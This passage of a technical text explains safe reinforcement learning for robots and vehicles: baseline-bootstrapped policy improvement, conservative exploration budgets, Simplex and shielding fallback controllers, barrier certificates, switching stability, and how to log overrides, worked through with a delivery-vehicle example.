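*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB, avoids multiplying ratios. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the learner depart from the baseline only where it has enough observations. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, unlike the critic's bootstrapping described earlier.) The algorithm is:

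1. Count how often each action occurs in each situation, and build a model of the environment from the observed rewards and transitions.
2. Mark every pair of situation and action with fewer than N observations.
3. Use the model to estimate the value of each action under the current policy.
4. In each situation, keep the baseline's probability for every marked action, and give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
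5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows one pass of step 4 for a vehicle with two situations and N = 30. An ordinary learner picks the action with the highest estimate.

| Situation and action | Observations | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide corner, coast | 50 | 16 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wide corner, brake gently | 600 | 15 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
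| Wide corner, brake firmly | 350 | 14 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow gate, coast | 5 | 19 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Narrow gate, brake gently | 60 | 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow gate, brake firmly | 35 | 15 | 35% | 0% | 95% |

Suppose the vehicle was lucky in its five attempts at coasting through the gate, and coasting is really worth 5 because the vehicle often clips the post. If the other estimates are correct, the ordinary learner's policy is worth 5 at the gate, the baseline 13.9 and SPIBB's policy 14.5. SPIBB still coasts 5% of the time because it cannot raise or lower that probability. A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. It has no guarantee, but it did better in most of the experiments.

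#### The guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)) − estimated improvement

where V is the largest possible size of a return, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. (The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof has it inside.) The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, an environment that doesn't change, and data that the baseline itself collected.

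For the two-situation vehicle, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the first term is about 271V. Since no policy can be worse than another by more than 2V, the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the first term to 0.1V would take about 220 million observations of each pair. In practice, researchers choose N by experiment, and the evidence for SPIBB comes from how it performs.

The evidence for staying with the baseline where data are thin is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues repeated a test on a 25-square grid 100,000 times, with a new data set each time. The ordinary learner beat the baseline on average but quite often produced a disastrous policy, even with a lot of data, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice. With the SPIBB variant, even the average of the worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline. When the baseline was poor and data were scarce, SPIBB was too cautious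 and the ordinary learner did better.

The vehicle's readings are continuous, so no situation repeats exactly. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted similar situations as partial repeats, and SPIBB performed better than the baseline, while standard DQN performed much worse. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which depends on a sensible measure of similarity.

To get more from the same data, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool observations from situations that share the same unknown probabilities. If the vehicle's chance of skidding depended only on the surface, all corners with the same surface could share one count. On some tasks, pooling cut the data needed more than 100-fold. However, one wrong estimate then affected many situations, so the worst runs fell further below the baseline than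 with standard SPIBB. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced this problem. All the losses stayed within ζ, but ζ was so large that this offers little reassurance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the amount of data needed for a formal guarantee as substantial.

### Exploring on a budget

SPIBB works from a fixed set of records, so it can't find out whether coasting through the gate is a good idea. *Conservative exploration* lets the learner try new actions but limits the total loss. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) analyses it for *bandits*, tasks in which each choice earns a reward and doesn't affect later choices. The paper's example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

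If the baseline earns μ per step on average and the company accepts losing at most a fraction α of that, the total expected reward after every step t must be at least (1 − α)μt. The amount above this floor is the *budget*. With a 90% floor and a baseline that earns 1 per step, each baseline step adds 0.1 to the budget and each step that earns nothing uses 0.9, so ninety baseline steps allow ten that earn nothing.

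The learner could save up a large budget before trying anything new. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts earlier. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute upper and lower confidence bounds on the average reward of every option.
2. Propose the option with the highest upper bound.
3. Work out the budget that would remain after trying it, using the lower bounds.
4. Try the option if that budget is not negative. Otherwise use the baseline.

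For the vehicle, the baseline earns 100 per trip and the floor is 90. An untested candidate has a lower bound of 0, so the vehicle must make nine baseline trips before the first trial. If the candidate also averages 100, its lower bound passes 90 after about 26 trips, after which it no longer uses up the budget. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm adds a fixed amount to the reward usually lost while learning, whereas building up the budget before learning starts multiplies that loss.

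But a floor on the total does not protect individual trips. After 900 baseline trips the budget is 9,000 points, enough for 100 trips in a row that earn nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore applies the floor to the expected reward of every episode, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to every round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) relaxes the floor in one version by checking the total only at set times, as a manager might every few days.

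In reinforcement learning, an action can affect what happens later. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that going back to the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget. If exploration takes the vehicle into a muddy lane, the baseline will also earn little there. The problem is smaller when every episode starts from the same place, as the vehicle's trips start from the depot. The paper's algorithm estimates a new policy's reward pessimistically and runs the policy only if the total would stay above the floor. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total never falls below the floor, though the actual total can, because even the best possible policy sometimes earns less than expected by chance.

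These floors count only reward. Preventing a collision on a particular trip takes a controller that can override single actions.

### Limits on the size of an update

PPO and related algorithms limit the size of each policy change without checking how much data supports it. The idea goes back to *conservative policy iteration*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. At each decision, it follows the candidate policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. If α is small enough and the learner's estimate of the candidate's advantage is accurate enough, the return can't fall. Thomas and colleagues found this impractical as a safeguard because, on a grid of 16 squares, it made no changes within the roughly 1,400 episodes they plotted.

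TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Its theory uses the largest divergence in any situation, but the practical algorithm limits the average over the situations in its data. An average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 in a situation that makes up 1% of the data. With the standard deviation of 0.2 used earlier, that could shift the vehicle's average acceleration there by 0.28 metres per second squared. The policy can therefore change the most in rarely visited situations, where there is the least data.

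PPO works with the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves that performance never falls if this ratio stays between 2 − C and C, for a C between 1 and 2. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, exact advantages and data from every situation. PPO only removes the gain in its objective from moving the ratio outside its range, so an update can still push it out. This helps explain why PPO's limit did not prevent the harmful updates that Rahn and colleagues found.

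Delgrange and colleagues extend their theory to learners that use a model of the environment, provided C is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% per update, whereas PPO commonly uses a limit of 10% or 20%. Their practical algorithm, DeepSPI, adds the model's prediction errors to the quantity that PPO limits, so that learning the model is less likely to push the policy too far. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO. This is evidence of better learning, but some updates may still have lowered the return.

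Small updates can also compound. With a limit of 20% per update, ten updates could multiply an action's probability by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, so a few lucky attempts could raise the probability of coasting through the gate from 5% to 31%. SPIBB would keep it at 5% until there were 30 observations, because it compares every new policy with the original baseline.

### What the records must contain

All the methods that learn from records need a baseline that varies its actions. If the vehicle coasts through the gate on 1% of trips, collecting 30 observations of coasting takes about 3,000 trips. If it never coasts there, SPIBB can only copy the baseline at the gate, and importance sampling will underestimate any candidate that does coast. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that offline methods implicitly assume the baseline varies enough.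 An operator can add random variation to the baseline to improve coverage, but only among actions that are safe to try.

The policy that collected the data also matters. When Laroche and colleagues used data from random actions instead of from the baseline policy, SPIBB still did better than the other methods, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer recorded episodes and a threshold of 10 or less.

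The recorded probabilities must also be accurate. If each is wrong by 1% in the same direction, a trip's weight after 600 decisions is wrong by a factor of almost 400.

Conservative exploration and High Confidence Policy Improvement also require an estimate of the baseline's average return. If selection bias inflates the estimate for the vehicle from 100 to 104, the floor rises to 93.6 and each baseline trip adds only 6.4 points to the budget, so the first trial should wait for 15 baseline trips instead of nine. Underestimating the baseline is more dangerous. If the operator measured it at 80 during a bad month, the floor would be 72, and the learner could lose 28% of the normal return without breaking the rule. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) includes a version that estimates the baseline's reward during learning, so it doesn't rely on a single old measurement.

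### When the environment changes

Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. The vehicle has no sensor for ice, so SPIBB would count dry and icy corners as the same situation. Hundreds of dry observations could then justify an action that is dangerous on ice. Conservative exploration would miscalculate its budget. The baseline averages 60 on ice, but software that assumes a fixed average of 100 would still add 10 points to the budget after every baseline trip. On average, each trip on ice should instead subtract 30 points, because it falls that far below the original floor of 90.

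Even in steady weather, old records become less relevant. Luo and colleagues note that practice changes the conditions a robot learns under, because parts wear and calibration drifts. Using only recent records reduces this problem but leaves less data. At six trips a day, the 3,500 trips in the earlier example would take 19 months to collect, a period that includes at least one winter and probably a change of tyres.

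Some recent methods for changing conditions offer different kinds of protection. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, use restarts to keep the learner exploring as conditions change. They limit the total reward lost relative to the best policy, but don't guarantee a minimum based on a baseline. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) predicts the coming conditions and adjusts the safety constraints to match. A similar system could lower the vehicle's permitted cornering speed when frost is likely, though it would set the wrong limit if the forecast were wrong.

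*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) protects what the policy has already learned. The method finds a region of network weights that it can certify as safe on an earlier task, within the range of that task's demonstration data. It then moves any later update that leaves the region back into it. In two small grid worlds, the policy stayed provably safe on the first task while it adapted to another. For the vehicle, this could preserve safe driving on dry paths while it learned to drive on ice, but it would not make driving on ice safe.

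These methods suit a fleet better than a single vehicle. Ten similar vehicles could collect 3,500 trips in about two months, before the season changed much. The operator of one vehicle will usually learn more from running the candidate for a few dozen trips in a simulator or on a closed course, and can use the old records to choose which candidates to test this way.

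## Handing control to a safe controller during operation

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the standard way to let a safe controller override a learned policy within a fraction of a second. It combines an *advanced controller*, which performs well but has not been proved safe, with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. A *decision module* checks the advanced controller's commands and switches to the fallback before the machine leaves the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can still recover.

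### How early to switch

Suppose the delivery company builds a larger vehicle for roads. It drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2. The fallback brakes as hard as possible, and the decision module checks the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle every 0.1 seconds.

From 10 metres per second, the vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. But switching at 10 metres would be too late, because the learned policy stays in control for 0.1 seconds after each check. In the worst case it accelerates the whole time:

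- The vehicle covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres before the next check.
- Its speed is then 10.2 metres per second, from which it needs 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres to stop.

The decision module must therefore switch to the safe controller when the clear distance is below about 11.4 metres. Above that, it can wait for the next check and the vehicle can still stop in time. This holds at every check, so the vehicle never leaves the recoverable region.

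The module can interrupt less often if it checks the policy's proposed command. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulate the machine for one step with that command and switch only if the result would be unrecoverable. The road vehicle then needs 11.4 metres if the proposed command is full acceleration, 11.0 if it is to hold speed and 10.0 if it is full braking.

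Frequent checks also keep the margin small. If the original footpath vehicle drives at 3 metres per second and can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, it must switch at 3.5 metres with ten checks per second. Its policy chooses actions twice per second, and if the checks ran at that rate, the vehicle would have to switch at 5.7 metres.

A trigger on average reward would act far too late, because CUSUM needs at least one finished trip and the road vehicle covers 11.4 metres in just over a second. A novelty trigger can act during a trip, but unfamiliar readings don't show whether the vehicle still has room to stop.

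The rule is safe only if its assumptions about the obstacle hold. A cyclist approaching at 5 metres per second covers another 10.7 metres before the vehicle stops, so the threshold rises to about 22 metres. Treating every obstacle as an oncoming cyclist would prevent such a collision, but the vehicle would brake for parked cars at twice the necessary distance.

### Neural Simplex: switching, retraining and switching back

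In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until a person re-enables the advanced controller. A delivery vehicle that waited for an engineer after every pushchair would deliver very little. The version by Phan and colleagues returns control automatically and retrains the network in the meantime:

1. The network proposes a command, and the decision module simulates it for one step. If the resulting state is recoverable, the machine carries out the command.
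2. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The machine never carries out the rejected command, but the software stores it as a training example with a large penalty.
3. While the fallback is in control, the network runs in *shadow mode*. It keeps proposing commands, which the software tries only in a one-step simulation. The software scores the results and updates the network at every step.
4. The decision module returns control once the machine is well inside the recoverable region. Alternatively, it simulates the retrained network for several steps and returns control if no new takeover would be needed.

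They tested this on a simulated rover, a disc 20 centimetres wide that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns in a random safe direction and drives on until the network can resume. After five million steps of ordinary training, the rover made 10,000 runs with the full system. The fallback took over in 456 of them and was in control for 70,974 steps in total, an average of about 16 seconds in each of those 456 runs.

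The table shows how the network performed alone, without the fallback, on the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates while in operation | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

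These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gains could be smaller on a new course. The retrained network also still needed the fallback in 8 of 1,000 runs.

The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller can't take a dose back, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. A state is therefore recoverable only if glucose would stay above 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off.

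Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 starting points, and the retrained one from none. The network's average return rose from 824 to 2,402. However, the undertrained network had plenty of room to improve, and the patient was a linear mathematical model.

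A fallback can protect against one hazard but not another. When an artificial pancreas turns its pump off, no new dose can lower glucose, but glucose can rise too high, so a fallback like this can only be temporary.

### Changing one command instead of handing over

*Shielding* corrects individual commands but leaves the learned policy in control. Suppose the road vehicle is 11.2 metres from an obstacle and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Simplex would switch to full braking. A shield could instead reduce the acceleration to 0.97 metres per second squared, the highest value that still lets the vehicle stop before the obstacle if it starts braking at the next check.

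This interferes less with the policy, but it can keep the vehicle at the edge of the recoverable region, where a small error in the model matters most. Full braking quickly builds a margin. Phan and colleagues point out that early shields also required a finite list of situations and actions, but a vehicle's speed and position vary continuously. Later methods handle continuous actions by solving an optimisation problem at each step to find the smallest change that makes the action safe.

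### When the fallback may be wrong

Proving that a fallback is safe is easy for a vehicle that can stop. It is much harder for a group of aircraft, which have to keep flying and avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.) Their decision module checks a specific plan from the fallback each time, and always keeps the last plan that passed:

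1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the machine to a permanently safe condition, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it in place of the old plan and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the stored plan.

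A plan for the road vehicle might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. If a bug makes the fallback produce a plan that steers into a wall, that plan fails the check and the vehicle follows its previous plan. As long as the vehicle starts with a safe plan and the model is accurate, the vehicle always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected proposals ten times, yet every robot arrived. The robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, and the minimum allowed was 1.7. In another simulation, the fallback for F-16 aircraft was a set of neural networks, a compressed version of a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft without further checks, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the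 checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, staying at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The checks also reduced unnecessary caution. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which required large detours. The Black-Box version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and fly straighter courses.

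The main practical difficulty is running the simulation fast enough. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so with 15 aircraft on one processor it would run only about four times faster than real time. At that speed, the two seconds between controller decisions would be enough to simulate about seven seconds of flight. A full avoidance manoeuvre can take much longer, so a real system would need faster code or more processors. If a check finished late, the aircraft would keep following their old plans, but the delay wouldn't cause a collision.

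### Deriving the switching rule from a barrier

A *barrier certificate* allows a faster check. It is a function h of the machine's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that can't fall from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. For the road vehicle, a suitable function is the clear distance d minus the stopping distance at speed v:

h = d − v²/(2 × 5)

Under full braking, d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. If h is positive when braking starts, the vehicle will stop before the obstacle.

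Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule from h automatically. Their method, BC-Simplex, predicts the value of h one step ahead with a Taylor expansion, which uses its current rate of change and higher derivatives. If the vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from a speed of 10, h changes at −14 metres per second and its second derivative is −2.8. After 0.1 seconds its value will be

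h − 14 × 0.1 − ½ × 2.8 × 0.1² = h − 1.414

The module must therefore switch when h is 1.414 or less, which means a clear distance of 11.4 metres, as before. The expansion is exact in this simple case but generally leaves an error, so the method subtracts an upper limit on that error and also switches if the state could leave the range where the limit holds.

The method is most useful where nobody could work out the threshold by hand. Damare and colleagues applied it to a simulated *microgrid*, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The barrier functions had up to 92 terms. The voltage from the solar panels had to stay within 3% of its target, and the controller acted every 3.2 milliseconds.

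One test of whether the rule was too cautious used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after an average of 127.4 steps, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit at an average of 130.2 steps. Because the switch comes so late, the rule gives up little performance. In the simplest of three configurations, a trained neural network reached the target voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback, and never triggered a switch in those tests.

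A margin this narrow depends on accurate timing. In the microgrid tests, the network ran on an off-campus computer, and its commands arrived one step late. If takeovers on the road vehicle were one step late, the switching distance would rise from 11.4 to 12.9 metres.

### When a sensor fails

All these rules rely on knowing where the machine is and what is around it. If the policy and the decision module share a camera, and mud on it hides an obstacle from both, the fallback will not start.

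*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller designed to keep a machine safe if its camera fails. The controller uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. It makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable without it, such as speed, and must end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the camera. Both plans begin with the same action, so if the camera fails at the next step, the machine can still carry out the rest of the fallback plan.

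This requirement changes how the machine behaves even when the camera works. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It slowed down near the edge, where it could still land on the near side, and crossed only once it had a plan for reaching the far side without vision. Another version, which looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, came down in the road. Similarly, the delivery vehicle shouldn't drive onto a level crossing until there is room for it on the other side, because stopping on the tracks is not a safe fallback.

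The system also needs to detect when the camera's information has become unreliable. Sinha and colleagues score how unusual the images look and use recorded failures to set the threshold for an alarm. To limit the risk of missing a failure to 5%, they set the threshold low enough that about 95% of the recorded failures would have raised an alarm. This requires at least 20 recorded failures, because with fewer the system has to raise an alarm all the time. The guarantee also requires new failures to resemble the recorded ones, so an operator who had recorded failures only in rain couldn't rely on it in fog.

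The researchers tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs, and with the accepted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the fallback's stops prevented the aircraft from running off. The rest were unnecessary, and each of them ended the run because the system can't yet return to normal operation after an alarm.

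### CALF-Wrapper: switching on the critic's value

The designs described so far need a model of the machine or a formal description of its safe states. CALF-Wrapper needs neither, but it serves a different purpose, which is to ensure that the machine eventually reaches a goal and stays there. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) revised and extended it.

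The method combines a trained policy with a fallback that reliably reaches the goal but may earn less reward. It also keeps a benchmark, which starts as the critic's value for the first state. At every step, it does the following:

1. If the machine is already at the goal, use the fallback. (The 2026 version added this rule.)
2. If the critic's value exceeds the benchmark by at least a threshold ν, use the learned policy and raise the benchmark to the new value.
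3. Otherwise, use the learned policy with probability p × λᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far, and the fallback the rest of the time.

Suppose the benchmark is 60, ν is 0.5 and p is zero. If the next three values are 60.3, 60.7 and 60.9, the method uses the fallback for the first, the learned policy for the second, and the fallback again for the third, because the benchmark has by then risen to 60.7.

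The guarantee holds because the learned policy gets only a finite number of turns. The critic's value has an upper limit, so the benchmark can rise by ν only a finite number of times. The probability in step 3 also shrinks fast enough that the learned policy gets only a finite number of extra turns. After that, the fallback is always in control and takes the machine to the goal.

This could take a long time, though. In the pendulum experiment, ν was about 0.0155 and the critic's value couldn't exceed zero. From a starting value of −200, the benchmark could rise nearly 13,000 times, but each run lasted only 200 steps, so the proof gives little assurance about any single run.

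The 2025 experiments covered two tasks with 30 trials per setting, and the most cautious setting always reached the goal. The 2026 version covers four tasks with 100 trials per setting and uses checkpoints from different stages of training to compare weak and strong policies. The table gives the results for swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright. "Conservative" uses p = 0, and each setting below it gives the learned policy more extra turns than the one above.

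| Controller | Weak policy: return | Goal reached | Fallback actions | Strong policy: return | Goal reached | Fallback actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | 100% | −373 | 100% | 100% |
| Conservative | −372 | 100% | 99.5% | −215 | 100% | 88.3% |
| Guarded | −376 | 100% | 90.4% | −203 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Balanced | −675 | 72% | 55.5% | −220 | 100% | 73.5% |
| Almost Open | −1,051 | 2% | 6.7% | −306 | 84% | 59.6% |
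| Learned policy alone | −1,096 | 0% | 0% | −341 | 77% | 0% |

With a strong learned policy, the combination did much better than either controller alone, even though the fallback supplied 88% of the actions in the Conservative setting. Part of that share is due to the rule that the fallback always acts at the goal, where it held the pendulum upright for the rest of the run. The learned policy seems to have helped mainly before the pendulum reached the goal.

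With a weak policy, the wrapper can get a lower return than the fallback alone. In a task of steering an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone, the fallback alone had an average return of −660. Adding a weak policy lowered this to −1,148 in the Conservative setting and −1,889 in the Guarded one, although the vehicle always reached its goal. Across all four tasks and six settings, the wrapper's return was significantly higher than the fallback's in 23 of 24 comparisons with strong policies, but with weak policies it was higher in one and lower in 15.

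Malaniya and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the critic by adding random noise to its values in the Conservative setting. Every run reached the goal, even when the noise was 200 times as large as ν, but the return fell markedly in two of the four tasks, partly because the method used the fallback more often.

The delivery vehicle could not use CALF-Wrapper without changes. In most of these tasks, the reward was negative until the machine reached its goal, so the critic's value rose along the way. But the delivery vehicle earns points for distance travelled, so its critic's value stays roughly level during a good trip and falls near the end. CALF-Wrapper would therefore leave the fallback in control for most of the trip. A reward that subtracted a point for every second until delivery would work better.

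Malaniya and colleagues also stress that CALF-Wrapper does not detect collisions or other broken limits. A pushchair on the path wouldn't trigger a switch unless the critic had learned to assign that situation a lower value. Even then, a fallback designed only to reach the goal might not stop, so the vehicle would still need the braking rule.

### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

Switching can itself cause trouble, even between two controllers that each work well alone. Michael Branicky gave a well-known example in the 1990s. Let x be a vehicle's sideways distance from its intended path and y its heading error, in suitable units. With the first controller they change at the rates

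x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −100x − y

and with the second at the rates

x′ = −x + 100y and y′ = −10x − y

Either controller alone brings both errors to zero, with the state spiralling steadily in to the origin at about five turns per time unit. With the first controller, y swings about three times as far as x, and with the second, the ratio is reversed.

Suppose a decision module uses the first controller when x and y have opposite signs and the second when they have the same sign. The first controller takes the state from x = 1 and y = 0 to x = 0 and y = −3.0. The second then takes it to x = −9.1 and y = 0. Each controller runs only while its spiral carries the state outwards. After one full turn, which takes 0.2 time units, x is 82. If the module uses the controllers the other way round, x shrinks to less than 0.01 in the same time.

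Testing each controller separately would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the switching rule. A correct Simplex rule would keep the state inside the recoverable region however often it switched, though the vehicle might swing back and forth within it. Rules based on reward, novelty or the critic's value usually have no such region to contain the motion.

#### Waiting long enough

One remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, during which a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. To calculate it, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the error that always decreases under a given controller. For Branicky's controllers, suitable functions are

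V₁ = 10x² + y² and V₂ = x² + 10y²

Each shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) while its own controller is in charge. At a switch, the measure changes from one function to the other, which can increase it by a factor of at most 10. The error is sure to shrink overall if the decrease between switches outweighs this increase:

10 × e^(−2τ) < 1, or τ > ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 time units

In the unstable example, the controllers switched every 0.05 time units. Keeping to the limit of 1.15 guarantees stability, but some faster switching patterns are stable too. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that a system stays stable despite an occasional early switch if the average time between switches is long enough.

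A dwell time can delay the response to an emergency. If a child runs into the road just after the learned policy has resumed control, the vehicle must brake without waiting for a timer. The minimum time should therefore apply only to the fallback, so that the system can switch to the fallback at once but must wait before switching back. This rule no longer meets the assumptions of the dwell-time proof, because the learned policy may run for less than the minimum time. Safety then depends on the recoverable region, and the wait only limits how often the controllers alternate.

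*Hysteresis* serves a similar purpose by using a different threshold for switching back. Suppose the road vehicle follows a slow cyclist at about 11.4 metres, and its distance sensor is accurate to within 0.2 metres. With a single threshold, measurement noise alone could make the vehicle change controllers several times a second. If the learned policy can resume only when the clear distance exceeds 15 metres, errors this small no longer cause repeated switching.

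The rover used hysteresis. At full speed, the fallback took over when the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away after the next step, and the network could resume at 0.81 metres. Phan and colleagues found that the exact margin had little effect on the rover's behaviour. BC-Simplex similarly returns control only when h, at its current rate of change, should stay positive for several steps. However, hysteresis does not guarantee a dwell time, because a fast-moving state can cross both thresholds in quick succession.

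### Updates that preserve stability

Updating a learned policy also replaces one controller with another. If the software does this while the vehicle is moving, a series of policies that are each stable on their own could together make the vehicle unstable, as in Branicky's example.

An update is safe at any moment if the old policy's Lyapunov function also decreases under the new policy. Both policies then reduce the same measure of error, so switching between them can't increase it. Branicky's controllers fail this test because the second can increase V₁, the first controller's Lyapunov function. At x = 1 and y = 1, V₁ is 11 and the second controller increases it at a rate of 1,958.

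If the policies have different Lyapunov functions, the dwell-time calculation shows how long to wait between updates. When an update can raise the measure by a factor of up to μ, and the measure shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), the wait must be longer than

τ = ln(μ)/λ

This λ is a rate of decrease, unlike the one in CALF-Wrapper. With a rate of 2 per second, an update that can raise the measure by 1% requires a wait of only 0.005 seconds, while one that can raise it tenfold requires 1.15 seconds. A controller that learns at every step can therefore remain stable if its updates are small enough. But it is hard to find a Lyapunov function for a neural network, especially one that has just changed.

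Changing policies only between trips, as suggested earlier for the fleet, makes such a proof unnecessary, because a stationary vehicle has no swing for the new policy to add to. Each policy must still be stable on its own and work with the braking routine.

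## What the controller learns from being overridden

When a fallback takes over, it also changes the experience the policy learns from. Suppose the road vehicle approaches a parked van and the policy proposes to accelerate. The fallback brakes instead, the vehicle drives around the van, and the trip earns its usual return of 100. If the software stores the proposed action with the result, the learner has an example in which accelerating towards a van led to a good return.

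The same error affects the critic. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating, which would cause a collision with a value of −50, and the fallback brakes hard instead. Braking gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state with a value of 16. The correct estimate for accelerating is −50, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the update moves it towards −1 + 0.99 × 16, or about 15. The policy will then propose accelerating more often, so the fallback will have to intervene more often.

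Storing the braking command instead gives the credit to the right action. But the learner still gets no evidence about accelerating, because the vehicle didn't accelerate. And an earlier decision to approach the van at full speed still leads to a good return.

### What the log must record

The software should log four things at every step.

| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
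| Proposed action | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Nobody can tell whether the policy still makes the mistake |
| Executed action | Brake at 5 m/s² | The proposal gets the credit for braking |
| Who acted | The fallback | The update treats braking as the policy's own choice |
| Why control changed | Clear distance below 11.4 m | A rescue looks the same as a routine stop by an operator |

The third entry also makes human corrections usable. Luo and colleagues note that a person often takes over when a robot errs, and that these takeovers provide corrective training data.

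An *intervention-censored critic* treats the result of the controller's proposed action as unknown from the moment of an override. If the controller proposes accelerating and the override brakes instead, the critic uses what follows to estimate the value of braking, but not the value of accelerating. Medical statisticians similarly call a patient's record *censored* when the patient leaves a trial early, because they know the patient was alive on leaving but not what happened next.

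Overrides hide the worst outcomes, so the training data still needs something to stand in for them. Suppose a shortcut returns 110 on eight trips in ten, and on the other two the vehicle would crash and return −100 if the fallback didn't stop it. Without the fallback, the shortcut would average 68. If the software deletes the two overridden trips, the average is 110, and the shortcut looks better than the usual route, which returns 100. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. The Neural Simplex Architecture stores a penalty for each rejected command, which takes the place of the missing outcome.

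### Safe interruptibility

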